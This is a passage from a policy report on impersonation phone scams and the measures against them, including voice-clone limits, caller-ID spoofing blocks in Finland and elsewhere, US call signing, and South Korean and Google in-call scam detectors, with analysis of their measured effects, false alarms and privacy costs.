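| Unnamed agent or foreign officer | Almost never | $140 million from foreign-police calls alone, January 2025 to July 2026 |
| Named local officer | Rarely, but recordings may be online | $36 million from calls about missed jury duty or court dates in the same period |
| Relative | Yes | Outside the FBI's count of impersonated officials |
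| Company executive | Often | $129 million alleged in one prosecution, $108 million in another case |

Named local officers fall somewhere in between. Sheriffs are usually elected and appear on local television, so some residents know how theirs sounds. A suspicious person might look up a video to compare, but a clone would probably still pass. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. But deputies' voices are much less familiar than sheriffs', and the Wake County woman didn't need to know the deputy's voice to expose the fraud, because she called the office on its real number.

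The FBI's figures allow a rough estimate of how much limits on cloning could save in this group. Jury-duty and court-date calls account for about $36 million, or 2%, of the $1.6 billion that people reported losing to impersonated officials. Suppose that callers used a clone in a quarter of these scams, and that it made victims 50% more likely to pay. Both numbers are invented, and probably generous. Clones would then be responsible for about $4 million in losses, or 0.25% of all losses to fake officials, which is the most that limits could save even if no scammer found another cloning program.

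The FBI has published figures for only some pretexts, so the rest of the total may include other calls in the names of local officers. If such calls made up a quarter of all losses, or $400 million, the same assumptions would put the cloned voices' share at about $44 million, still under 3% of all losses.

A familiar voice matters most when scammers impersonate relatives. In July 2026 a parent in Boone County, Missouri, received a call that displayed their daughter's name and number. A voice like the daughter's said she had been kidnapped at gunpoint, and then someone else demanded money, according to Patton (2026), in *Boone County Sheriff's Office warns residents after AI swatting call*. Watauga Online's *Avery County sheriff warns of AI voice cloning scam targeting families* describes a caller who used a son's voice and knew which schools he had attended. A frightened parent may also mistake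 a stranger's sobs for their child's, and virtual kidnappers relied on that long before cloning was available. Still, the cloned sister in distress was the most successful story that Heiding and colleagues tested. These calls are coercive, but the caller claims to be a kidnapper or a relative, not an official, so any money saved by limits on voice cloning would not appear in the figures for government impersonation.

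Scams that impersonate executives take the largest sums, so the criminals behind them have the most incentive to get around limits on voice cloning. A gang that takes $5 million from each company can afford a powerful computer, a technician and many attempts at a convincing clone. Consent checks are more likely to stop someone who wants to scare a neighbour out of $500. Companies can protect themselves more dependably if they require a second employee to confirm any large transfer by calling the executive on a number the company already holds.

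## Faked caller numbers: call blocking in Finland and caller authentication in the United States

Calling an executive back on a known number works because the phone network determines where an outgoing call goes. The number shown on an incoming call is much less reliable because the caller's phone company sends it with the call, and the companies that carry the call further usually cannot check it. Spoofing makes a false number or name appear on the recipient's phone. Social Security impostors used it to display the numbers of real government offices.

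The weakness dates from a time when a few phone companies ran the network and trusted one another. *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points* (Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves, 2024) reports that more than 1,000 companies now make up the North American network and that most carry calls over the internet. A call often crosses several networks, and each records only the network that handed it the call. Phone companies cannot simply ban callers from showing a number other than the one they are calling from, because a business may lawfully display its main number on calls from any of its lines.

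To counter faked caller numbers, Finland blocks calls that arrive from abroad showing a Finnish number, unless the caller could really be using that number abroad. The United States requires phone companies to sign calls digitally so that the receiving company can check who vouched for the number.

### Finland's block on its own numbers

In 2020 and 2021, people in Finland lost €7.1 million to callers who posed as technical support staff, often using numbers that looked Finnish. Traficom, the Finnish communications regulator, changed its rules in May 2022. The new obligations took effect on 1 July 2022 for landline numbers and on 2 October 2023 for mobile numbers (Traficom, *Obligations of the Regulation come into effect*, 2023).

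Finland blocked faked landline numbers first because they are easier to identify. A call from abroad that shows a Finnish landline number is almost certainly fake, unless it comes from a Finnish firm's call centre in another country. A call from abroad that shows a Finnish mobile number may come from a Finn on holiday. *Scam calls damage trust in Finnish phone numbers*, from Elisa, one of the country's largest phone companies, explains that operators could not tell whether such a caller was really abroad. To apply the rule for mobile numbers, the receiving company has to ask the operator that issued the number, which knows where the phone is connected.

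Unlike operators in many countries, Finnish operators already had to ensure that numbers on domestic calls were genuine, so, according to NCSC-FI, Traficom's cyber security centre, spoofing affected only calls from abroad. Blocking at the border could therefore stop nearly all of it.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Losses to technical support calls | €7.1 million in 2020–2021 | About €2,700 in 2022, of which €600 came after the July rule |
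| Foreign calls with a spoofed number | Up to 87% | About 3% |
| Police reports of these scams | Not published with the loss figures | Only a few in 2022 |

The percentages come from Elisa, as reported in *Finns lost millions to scam calls* (2025), a blog post by the IT company Tieto. NCSC-FI's *Weekly review 39/2025* (2025) gives a similar starting figure of up to 90%. The European Crime Prevention Network's *Scam call and payment fraud prevention* describes the drop in police reports.

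Call volumes are the most direct evidence. In the first two weeks of the mobile rule, operators blocked more than 200,000 calls on several days, and about 60% of calls from abroad showing a Finnish mobile number were fake. Callers seem to have given up quickly. Elisa alone has blocked nearly 26 million calls since 2021, according to TelecomDrive's *How Elisa Innovation is Stopping Scam Calls in Finland*. That averages fewer than 20,000 a day over four years.

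The fall in losses is harder to credit to the rule, because most of it came before the rule. If victims lost €2,700 in all of 2022 and €600 after the July rule, they lost only about €2,100 in the first half of the year, compared with an average of nearly €300,000 a month in 2020 and 2021. Elisa's blocking is a likely explanation. The company began to block spoofed Finnish numbers in 2021, and *Finnish call blocking solution reveals phone scammers playbook* reports that scammers kept trying for a couple of weeks before they stopped. But authorities and phone companies also began working together on scam calls that year (Traficom, 2024), and publicity about the scam may have made people warier. Nobody can separate these effects without a similar country that did nothing to compare with Finland.

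Callers also adapted to the two-stage rule. While it protected only landline numbers, spoofing of Finnish mobile numbers grew, which annoyed the people whose numbers scammers used.

### How American phone companies sign calls

The US system has the awkward name STIR/SHAKEN, after the two sets of technical standards behind it. The FCC required large phone companies to adopt it by 30 June 2021. FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes the steps:

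1. The company that puts a call on the network creates a short digital record with its own name, the caller's number and a letter from A to C.
2. It signs the record with a certificate that only approved phone companies can obtain, and sends it along with the call.
3. The receiving company uses a public key to check that the signature is valid and that nobody has altered the record.
4. It can then use the result to help decide whether to connect, label or block the call.

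The letter indicates how much the signing company knows. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, gives the share of calls with each letter that it identified as robocalls.

| Level | Knows the customer? | Confirms the customer's right to the number? | Robocalls, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 1.6% |
| B | Yes | No | 3.8% |
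| C | No, it only passes the call on | No | 7.8% |

Even a correct level A signature does not show who is calling, which is what matters most in an impersonation scam. If a gang rents a number in its own name, or a shell company's, and phones people as the "Social Security Administration", the phone company can truthfully confirm that its customer may use that number, but nothing in the signature shows that the customer is not the agency. Prasad and colleagues compare the signature to a postmark. In October 2025 the FCC proposed that any phone company showing customers a level A mark must also show a verified caller name, which would address the problem more directly.

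### Scam calls with valid signatures

Prasad and colleagues checked whether robocallers had adapted by using honeypots, phone lines that researchers or companies set up to collect unwanted calls. One honeypot received more than 10 million calls between April 2019 and May 2024. About 60% of its calls carried a signature in November 2021, when it began recording signatures, and about 80% did in May 2024. In 2024, 51% of its calls and 44% of calls to a second, commercial honeypot had level A signatures.

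By comparison, TransNexus found that 54.8% of all calls to its customers in August 2026 arrived with a signature, the highest share it has recorded. Unwanted calls therefore seem to be signed at least as often as ordinary ones. The comparison is rough because the first honeypot uses internet phone numbers, which calls can reach without passing through older equipment that drops signatures. Also, not every unwanted call is a scam. Still, anyone who trusted signed calls would have trusted most of the calls to the honeypots.

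TransNexus's own figures support a similar conclusion. Level A calls are the least likely to be robocalls, but there are far more of them. Combining each level's robocall rate with its share of calls implies that about 39% of signed robocalls had level A.

Some phone companies award level A too easily. The technical standard lets each company decide what counts as a right to use a number. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls with President Biden's cloned voice, gave level A to a customer that had merely certified its own right to the numbers. Other companies profit from carrying illegal calls. One call-tracing company told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed.

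Robocallers can also meet the standard without faking a number, by renting real ones. The FCC (2025) acknowledged that robocallers had used the spread of internet phone companies with access to numbers to get around its rules on signing and tracing calls.

### Where signatures go missing

Signatures travel only over internet-based phone networks. If any part of a call's route uses older equipment, the signature is lost, even if both ends are modern. Calls between the largest carriers mostly avoid this. The call-analysis company TNS (2025) found signatures on 84% of the traffic among seven large US carriers in the first half of 2025. According to TransNexus figures quoted by the FCC, the share of calls arriving with a signature across the wider network fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, then recovered in 2026.

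Some of the loss may be deliberate. A debt collectors' association and other groups told the FCC that scammers route calls through old equipment to strip the signature. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) examines a workaround that sends the signed record separately over the internet, and the receiving company matches it to the call. In April 2025 the FCC proposed requiring some solution for older networks, but a year later it had not settled on one.

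Foreign calls are the other large gap. The first US company to receive a call from abroad, known as a gateway, must sign the call if it is unsigned and shows a US number. But the gateway does not know the caller, so it can sign only at level C. *Robocalls* (2026) lists foreign calls and older circuits as the two reasons that signing has failed to cut robocalls, and notes that robocallers have adapted to both.

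### Robocall volumes and enforcement

Calls to the older honeypot fell by between 25% and 50% over five years, but Prasad and colleagues could not attribute the decline to any one cause. Complaints to the FTC barely changed. A commercial index that also counts lawful calls put US robocalls at 52.5 billion in 2025, almost the same as the 52.8 billion in 2024 (Sivesind, 2026, *52.5B Robocalls in 2025*).

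Action against individual phone companies looks more effective. The FTC sent warnings to companies that had brought illegal calls into the country, and Prasad and colleagues found that about 99% of the scam campaigns named in the warnings had stopped by 2024. But investigators were slow to trace the campaigns, which the honeypot had picked up an average of 387 days earlier. The most resilient campaign, which threatened to cut off people's electricity within 30 minutes, had spread its calls over ten phone companies.

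The 99% figure may also be too high. The researchers defined a campaign as a set of calls that play nearly the same recording, so a gang that wrote a new script would count as having stopped. Voice agents would make this worse, since they can word every call differently.

### What the FCC did in 2026

Most of the FCC's actions in 2026 were proposals. In March the FCC (2026) proposed requiring every company that receives phone numbers, directly or indirectly, to certify that it follows robocall rules. This would cover companies that resell numbers, according to *FCC Targets Illegal Robocalls with Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft. In July the FCC (2026) proposed stricter entry requirements for the Robocall Mitigation Database, which a phone company must join before others may accept its calls.

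The broadest proposal, made in May, would require phone companies to check the ownership, finances and legal record of any company whose calls they carry. It would also bar them from deliberately sending a call through old equipment when a modern route was available, and require them to block unsigned internet calls showing North American numbers. The register had 10,872 companies in April 2026, so the proposal's effect depends heavily on how many carry out the checks. The rules on checking other companies would take effect at least 12 months after the final version, so late 2027 at the earliest.

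The blocking proposal exempts gateways, so the US would still let in unsigned foreign calls that show American numbers, while Finland blocks the equivalent calls. The FCC could not copy the Finnish rule exactly because the United States shares the country code +1 with Canada and several Caribbean countries. A call from abroad that shows a +1 number is therefore often genuine. US phone companies are already allowed to block calls that show numbers that should never place calls, which helps when a government office uses a line only for incoming calls.

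In October, the FCC also banned a provider from the network for robocall violations (D'Attaray, 2026, *FCC Bans Mexico IP Phone after Robocall Violations*). On 19 November, it barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from obtaining US numbers directly (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). The FCC based that decision on national security as well as robocalls. Scammers can still rent numbers from other companies.

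### Britain, Australia, Singapore and India

Other governments have mostly chosen blocking. Ofcom, the British regulator, considered call signing but decided in February 2024 not to go ahead for the time being. That July it told phone companies to block calls from abroad that show British landline numbers. It reported that BT, which had started early, had stopped up to a million calls a day in its first month. In Australia, an industry code has required phone companies to trace and block scam calls since December 2020. They had blocked more than two billion calls by late 2024, according to the regulator.

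In October 2024, India's telecommunications department switched on a central system to block calls from abroad that showed Indian numbers. In the first 24 hours it stopped about 13.5 million such calls, or 90% of the total. The department later warned that fraudsters had moved to genuine foreign numbers. Digital arrest complaints fell only slightly in the first months of 2025. They fell much further later that year, but by then the government and the courts had taken many other steps.

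Singapore has added a plus sign to calls from abroad since 2020 and blocks those that imitate local numbers. Its police nevertheless recorded 1,504 cases of scammers impersonating government officials in 2024, up from 897 in 2023, and losses rose from S$92.5 million to S$151.3 million.

The counts of blocked calls that regulators often publish are a poor measure of harm. An automated dialler that keeps retrying a blocked route raises the count without any risk to the public, while one call that gets through by another route may cost a victim all their money. Only Finland's figures connect blocking to a fall in losses, and they cover one type of scam in a small country.

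### Where callers go instead

The simplest alternative is to use a real foreign number. Traficom warned in 2023 that callers could pick numbers starting with +29, which resemble the 0295 numbers of Finnish authorities, or withhold their number. Elisa later introduced a service to block unwanted foreign calls and found that scammers dialled the same person from several countries' numbers in quick succession. Scammers must lose some victims by using foreign numbers, because Finns have learned not to answer unknown ones.

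A SIM box, a device that holds dozens or hundreds of SIM cards, makes a foreign call look domestic. It receives the call over the internet and places an ordinary local call from one of its cards. Border blocks therefore don't apply, and a signing system may give the call level A because the card and its number are real. TNS names SIM boxes as one reason for falling trust in level A. In October 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced the seizure in Latvia of about 1,200 SIM boxes with 40,000 active cards.

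Phone companies can look for signs of SIM boxes, though. Haraburda, a product manager at TNS, suggests checking for rapid changes of SIM card and sudden jumps in traffic. The equipment also has to be in the country, where police can seize it, and Traficom considers domestic subscriptions much easier to act against than calls from abroad.

Calls over WhatsApp and similar apps bypass all these checks because they never enter the phone network. Digital arrest scammers already move their victims to video apps, partly so they can watch them. Only the company that owns the app can see the account behind such a call.

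It is unclear whether displacement has cancelled out Finland's gains. People there lost €62.9 million to scams of all kinds in 2024, but this total includes online fraud, so it cannot be compared with the earlier figure for technical support calls. Scammers still often pose as officials. Traficom has received reports of callers claiming to be specialists from its own cyber security centre.

### Blocking people and blocking machines

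A border block works equally well against human and automated callers, because the network rejects the call before anyone speaks. Measures that stop only some calls hurt call centres slightly more than scammers using voice agents, because a call centre pays its staff while they wait for someone to answer, whereas a voice agent costs almost nothing until then.

Lists of known scam numbers are a partial measure of this kind. Prasad and colleagues found that a list drawn from one honeypot could have stopped at most 16% of the calls to the other. Robocallers change numbers too fast for such lists to stop more. More than half of the 6,010 callback numbers in the first honeypot's recordings were in use for less than a day.

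Limiting how many calls a new number can place would affect automated callers more than human ones, since the main advantage of automation is volume. If phone companies let a new number place only 100 calls a day, the invented call centre from earlier would need 2,000 numbers to place its million calls in a five-day week. The voice agents that replaced it would need 20,000 to place ten million. At an assumed $1 each, the 20,000 numbers would cost $20,000, a small expense for a gang taking $3.3 million.

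Limiting how many numbers each customer can have would be a bigger obstacle. If a new customer could have only 50 numbers until the phone company had checked its identity, the call centre would need 40 accounts and the voice agents would need 400. Each account needs a plausible business behind it, and opening hundreds in a week would be hard to hide. The gang could spread the accounts over many phone companies, as the electricity scammers did, so the companies would have to share information to detect them.

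The limits would inconvenience some honest callers, such as a new clinic sending appointment reminders, though a company could lift them once it had checked the customer. They would also need to be based on a number's calling history instead of its age, or gangs would buy numbers early and leave them unused until the limits expired. They would not stop scams run with kits like ATHR, in which victims place the call themselves, or a gang that needs only a few numbers to hold one victim for two weeks.

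## Scam warnings during the call: South Korean carriers and Google's phones

If a scam call gets through the network, in-call detection software on the recipient's phone can still analyse the call in progress and warn of a likely scam. South Korea's three mobile carriers, KT, SK Telecom and LG Uplus, all offer it, and Samsung includes it in the phone app on its newer handsets. People in South Korea lost 1.26 trillion won (about $920 million) to voice phishing in 2025, according to police figures reported in *AI 보이스피싱 탐지, 대통령상 받았다* (박, 2026). Callers who impersonated institutions took 79% of that amount.

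### Analysing the words and analysing the voice

Some detectors check whether a conversation follows the pattern of a scam, and others check whether the voice is synthetic. LG Uplus's calling app, ixi-O, does both. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, describes the conversation detector in *Real-time On-device Vishing Detection and Anti-DeepVoice Protection* (2025). The software isolates the speech and turns it into text, and a small language model checks whether the text resembles a scam. LG Uplus trained the model on data from real scams, provided by the police and the National Forensic Service, after removing personal details. When the model flags a call, the phone sounds an alert and shows a pop-up. KT's detector also turns speech into text for a small language model, according to Mobile World Live's *kt trials voice phishing detection*. Because these conversation detectors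 analyze words, a voice agent posing as a prosecutor should trigger them as readily as a person would.

The synthetic-voice detector, which LG Uplus calls Anti-DeepVoice, looks for abnormal high frequencies that speech synthesis leaves behind and ignores the words, according to Asia Business Daily's *Free AI Phishing Blocker"... LG Uplus Aims for 6 Million ixi-O Users*. The company trained it on 3,000 hours of call data, and it classifies a voice in about five seconds (Asia Business Daily's *Catching Voice Phishing in Just 5 Seconds... LG Uplus Commercializes 'Anti-DeepVoice'*). A conversation detector is slower because it has to wait until the caller says something incriminating. But Anti-DeepVoice would miss a human reading the fake prosecutor's script, and it might flag a clinic's automated reminder.

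The carriers also compare callers' voices with recordings of known scammers. KT launched this check in July 2025, after the National Forensic Service spent about ten months preparing the recordings, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Commercializes Real-Time Voice Phishing Detection with Speaker Recognition*. The check should work well against gangs that keep the same callers. But a gang using voice agents can easily switch to another stock voice, and flagging a stock voice would also flag every lawful business that uses it.

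All of this analysis runs on the handset. Carriers can also look for scams in the network, using calling patterns instead of the conversation. SK Telecom blocked 250 million spam and phishing calls this way in 2025, according to Digital Today. That is far more than any count of in-call warnings, but it includes ordinary spam.

### What the carriers' figures measure

| Detector | Period | Reported accuracy | Reported results |
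|---|---|---|---|
| KT | First two months, early 2025 | 90.3% | 392 high-risk calls, 16 billion won saved |
| KT | First half of 2025 | 91.6% | 14.6 million calls analysed, 71 billion won saved |
| KT | All of 2025 | 97.2% by the last quarter | 46.8 million calls analysed, 3,000 scams prevented |
| LG Uplus, conversation | From November 2024 | 95% | About 2,000 suspicious calls a month |
| LG Uplus, synthetic voice | First month, mid-2025 | Not given | Over 5,500 calls, 290 billion won saved |

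The accuracy figures do not show what share of scams the detectors catch. KT based its 90.3% on 1,528 calls that its software had flagged, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT AI Voice Phishing Detection Service Prevents 16 Billion KRW in Damage*, so the figure leaves out scams that the software missed. KT matched only 392 of those calls, about a quarter, to a police blacklist or to someone impersonating police or prosecutors. If the software was right about 90.3% of them, KT must have had other evidence for nearly 1,000 more. Commsrisk's *False Positives for Voice Phishing AI on Korean Phones* points out that KT acknowledged false alarms on lawful calls about bills and payments but did not say how often they happened.

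The savings estimates are even less reliable. KT multiplied its 392 calls by 41 million won, the average loss per voice phishing case in 2024. That assumes everyone who received a warning would otherwise have paid, although most people who get a scam call do not. LG Uplus's estimate of 290 billion won, from GSMA's *Real-time on-device vishing detection and anti-deepvoice protection*, is about 53 million won per flagged call. The total is nearly three times what the country lost to voice phishing in an average month of 2025.

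### Why South Korean losses fell

Reported voice phishing losses rose from 854.5 billion won in 2024 to 1,257.8 billion in 2025. They then fell by 43% to 632.4 billion won between October 2025 and July 2026, compared with the same months a year earlier, while the number of cases recorded by police fell by 40% to 12,554, according to Money Today's *Voice phishing incidents decline for 10th consecutive month…Losses down by 43%* (2026). The average loss per case hardly changed, so nearly all of the drop in losses came from fewer victims.

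The order of events makes it hard to credit in-call detection with starting the decline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | LG Uplus launches ixi-O |
| January 2025 | KT launches its detector |
| September 2025 | Police form a joint response team |
| October 2025 | Police bring suspects back from Cambodia; cases begin to fall |
| November 2025 | Carriers and Samsung begin suspending scammers' numbers, usually within ten minutes |
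| December 2025 | Government programme makes detection a basic function on Samsung phones and in the carriers' apps |

Losses kept rising for most of 2025, when two carriers already had detectors, and began to fall two months before the wider roll-out. Financial News' *Police Report Decline in Phishing Crimes Starting October* (2025) attributes the fall to the police team and the Cambodian arrests. A five-month crackdown also caught 26,130 suspects (Financial News' *Massive crackdown on phishing crimes over five months* (2026)).

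Detection may have contributed to a later fall in cases. The Korea Times' *Voice phishing crimes drop 40% thanks to tougher measures* (2026) reports that cases fell 32.8% in October from a year earlier, and that the year-on-year fall had reached 61.7% by July 2026. But over the same months, the authorities also blocked 115,088 phone numbers, and banks began sharing data on suspected scams with carriers and investigators. The Financial Services Commission's *Vice Chairman presides over joint meeting on anti-voice phishing measures* (2026) estimates that the data sharing prevented about 66 billion won in losses. Even if that estimate is right, it accounts for only about a seventh of the fall in losses.

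Criminals do not seem to have replaced the lost income with other frauds. Losses to investment, romance and similar scams also fell, from 332.6 billion won in the last quarter of 2025 to 293.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Police Take Action*.

A better test is possible because Samsung's detector works only on phones with recent software (One UI 8.0 or higher). Police could record which version each victim's phone was running and compare victims with other Samsung owners of similar age. Comparing the same people before and after the update would be stronger, because owners of newer phones differ in other ways.

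### Google's detector is off by default

Google's Scam Detection analyses calls on its Pixel phones, and Google has extended it to Samsung's Galaxy S26. Pixel 9 and later models use Gemini Nano, a small version of Google's language model that runs on the phone, and older Pixels use simpler software. Google reports in *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* that Gemini Nano did better than its other models in a trial, but gives no error rates. Google's help page, *Use Scam Detection*, warns that the feature is "not 100% accurate".

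Google's scam detector for calls is off by default, while its detector for chat messages is on. People who turn on a scam detector have probably heard about scams already, and the staged calls suggest that people who haven't heard about them need the most help. Samsung's detector is on by default, according to *Samsung Electronics, 3 mobile carriers detect voice phishing in real time* (Kim, 2026). KT's detector is available to customers of any carrier, but they must install two apps, according to *Voice Phishing Surging Over Lunar New Year, Detected in Real Time* (Asia Business Daily).

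*Staying One Step Ahead* explains that Google never analyses calls with people in the phone owner's contacts. Samsung analyses only calls from unknown numbers. These limits protect privacy and prevent many false alarms, but scammers can avoid detection by faking a contact's number. The kidnapping call in Boone County displayed the daughter's name and number, so a detector with these limits would have ignored it.

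### Most warnings can be false

As with an AI provider's filters, lawful calls greatly outnumber scams, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 200 of 100,000 calls are scams. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other calls would give 180 correct warnings and 998 false ones, so about one warning in seven would be correct.

Excluding calls from known contacts greatly reduces false warnings. If 80,000 of those calls come from contacts and none is a scam, the detector analyses the other 20,000 and gives 198 false warnings alongside the same 180 correct ones, so nearly half of its warnings are right.

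Scams may be much rarer than in this example. KT prevented 3,000 scams among 46.8 million calls, or about 6 per 100,000, although the true rate is higher because the software misses some scams. At 6 per 100,000, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would give more than 150 false warnings for each correct one.

KT's software must have a far lower false-alarm rate than that. At its early-2025 pace, it analysed about five million calls in two months. If the 1,528 flagged calls were its only warnings in that time, it flagged about 0.03% of calls, so its false-alarm rate could not have been higher. A detector can achieve such a low rate by warning only about the most obvious scams, but it will then miss others.

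KT's false alarms involved billing calls, which, like coercive scams, mention money owed and a deadline. KT planned to reduce false alarms by expanding its list of approved callers. Such a list relies on callers' numbers being genuine, so a scammer who faked a listed company's number might avoid a warning.

### Synthetic voices over a phone line

People are poor at recognising AI voices, so a reliable detector would be useful. ASVspoof 2021, an international competition for detecting synthetic speech, included a test on phone audio. The organisers sent human and synthetic speech over phone and internet connections that compressed it in various ways. They scored each detector by its equal error rate, which is the error rate when the detector is set so that the share of synthetic voices it misses equals the share of human voices it wrongly flags.

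The best entry had an equal error rate of 1.3%, compared with about 9% to 19% for the organisers' reference systems. Another part of the competition used audio compressed for online media, including synthetic speech from sources that were not in the detectors' training data. The best error rate there was 15.6%.

Unfamiliar voices are the greater difficulty, because scammers can adopt a new speech program as soon as it appears. In *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022) tested published detectors on internet recordings of politicians and celebrities and found that performance worsened by as much as 1,000%. Traditional phone lines are also a problem for detectors that rely on high frequencies, such as LG Uplus's, because they remove those frequencies, along with parts of a watermark. Modern mobile calls carry sound up to 7,000 hertz or more.

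Even a detector that matched the competition's best error rate, 1.3%, would wrongly label about 1,300 of every 100,000 human calls as machine-generated. False alarms also make LG Uplus's count of 5,500 synthetic-voice calls in a month hard to interpret. A detector that wrongly flagged one human voice in a thousand would produce the same count from 5.5 million calls.

A correct "synthetic" label will also become weaker evidence of a scam as more lawful businesses use AI callers. Suppose half of the 200 scam calls in the earlier example use synthetic voices, as do 500 lawful calls. A perfect detector would flag 600 calls, and one in six would be a scam. If lawful businesses made 5,000 such calls, only one flagged call in 51 would be a scam. This may already be happening in South Korea. Anti-DeepVoice flagged 5,500 calls in its first month, while LG Uplus's conversation detector has averaged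 2,000 a month, so many of the synthetic voices probably weren't following a recognisable scam script.

The label is most useful when the caller claims to be a particular person, because a synthetic voice is normal in a call from a delivery company but alarming in a call from someone's sister. Detectors could therefore analyse both the caller's words and the sound of the voice. *A Multimodal Voice Phishing Detection System Integrating Text and Audio Analysis* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that does this. *KT, AI로 보이스피싱 잡는다…고객보호 브랜드 '안심365' 선봬* (차, 2026) reports that KT's latest detector, released in November 2026, also analyses the caller's speaking speed and tone.

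Scammers can adapt to conversation detectors too. Anyone can buy the phone or install the app, so a gang could test its script on the detector in private and reword it until no warning appears. A voice agent could then use the new wording on every call. Demands for secrecy and payment are harder to disguise, both from these detectors and from a provider's filters. Scammers can also avoid detection by moving victims to a video app, as in digital arrest scams, since these detectors analyse calls made through phone apps.

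### Jamming the machine's hearing

A phone could disrupt an automated caller's speech recognition instead of trying to detect the caller. *ASRJam* (Grabovski, Gressel and Mirsky, 2025) proposes altering the victim's voice before it reaches the caller, so that a voice agent's speech recognition makes mistakes while a human caller can still follow. Its version, EchoGuard, adds echo and reverberation. In a study with 39 people, EchoGuard best balanced disrupting speech recognition with sounding tolerable, compared with three earlier methods.

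This approach doesn't require a detector, because a human caller would notice only a strange-sounding line. It would stop working if speech recognition became better at handling echoes, which developers already want for people speaking in kitchens and cars. Voice agents that use a single speech model have no separate transcription step to attack, though the distortion might still confuse them. It would also disrupt lawful AI callers, such as a clinic's agent confirming an appointment. Ordinary apps cannot alter the sound of a phone call, so phone makers would have to build the feature in.

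A gang could also respond by passing the call to a person when its software can't process the speech, but jamming would still reduce the savings that make voice agents attractive.

### Whether people heed the warning

The carriers publish counts of warnings and estimates of money saved, which do not show how many warned people hung up. The only experimental evidence comes from the staged prosecutor call in *SCRIPTMIND*, where AI warnings raised listeners' suspicion and kept it higher as the call went on. But those listeners knew the call might be a scam and had nothing to lose.

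*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how people responded to more than 25 million real warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates, which are often false alarms. If people respond to phone warnings the same way, a detector that often flags genuine calls from banks will lead them to ignore its warnings by the time a scammer calls.

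A caller can also argue with a warning more easily than a website can. Social Security impostors told victims what to say to suspicious shop staff, and a fake prosecutor could just as easily say that a pop-up means criminals have tampered with the phone. A victim holding the phone to one ear may not see the pop-up, so SK Telecom adds sounds and vibrations. KT's latest version also gives the reason for a warning. That might help a victim who has been told to expect a warning, because a specific reason is harder to explain away.

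LG's *서울경찰청과 공조해 보이스피싱 피해 막았다* (2025) describes a victim whom a pop-up warning would probably not have helped. In February 2025, police and LG Uplus staff visited a customer in Seoul who was about to transfer a large sum. Scammers had installed an app on the customer's phone that intercepted every call, so calls to the police or the prosecutors' office went to the gang. The customer thought the real officers were scammers and believed them only after going with them to a police station. The usual advice to hang up and call the agency doesn't work on a phone with such an app.

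Alerting someone other than the victim avoids this problem. In April 2026 SK Telecom launched a service that alerts family members to suspected scam calls, according to the OECD's *SK Telecom Launches AI-Driven Family Alert System to Prevent Voice Phishing* (2026), and LG Uplus has added a similar feature. KT agreed in 2025 to pass its alerts to K-Bank, an online bank, which can then suspend withdrawals. Neither approach depends on the victim's judgement, and both restore some of the outside contact that callers try to cut off.

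False alarms do more harm when a bank acts on them, because a frozen account may stop a rent payment, while someone can dismiss a mistaken pop-up in a second. In the 100,000-call example, a bank that froze an account after every alert would freeze 998 by mistake to protect 180 customers. It would do much less harm if it acted only when an alert coincided with a large transfer to a new account.

### Listening to private calls

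In-call detection software analyses private conversations, so the companies stress that it runs on the handset. Google does not store the audio or send it anywhere. SK Telecom also keeps call data off its servers, according to Financial News. South Korea's privacy regulator approved the KT and LG Uplus systems in July 2025 after a review (Lee (2025), in *KT, LG Uplus get PIPC approval for AI-powered phishing-detection model*).

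An alert to a bank or a relative leaves the phone even if the audio doesn't. It reveals that the customer took a suspicious call, and if the detector was wrong, that call may have been from a debt collector.

Matching scammers' voices requires voiceprints, the sets of features that identify speakers. Korean law treats voiceprints as sensitive data that normally requires the person's consent. Because scammers won't consent, the government exempted the carriers and extended the exemption to Samsung in July 2026, according to 이데일리's *"범인 동의 없어도 성문 분석"…AI 보이스피싱 방지 앱 나온다* (2026). The exemption requires the software to extract only features from which nobody can rebuild the voice, and to compare them on the handset. By September 2026 these checks had produced 5,782 "dangerous voice" warnings.

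Processing on the handset also makes the detectors harder to improve and evaluate, because the company never hears the scams its software missed. LG Uplus had previously used only transcripts to train its AI, but in August 2026 it began asking ixi-O users for permission to collect original call recordings, according to 박 (2026), in *[단독] LG유플러스 익시오, 통화음성원본 제한적 수집 …보이스피싱 탐지 고도화*. Those recordings also contain the voice of the other person on the line, who might not use the app.
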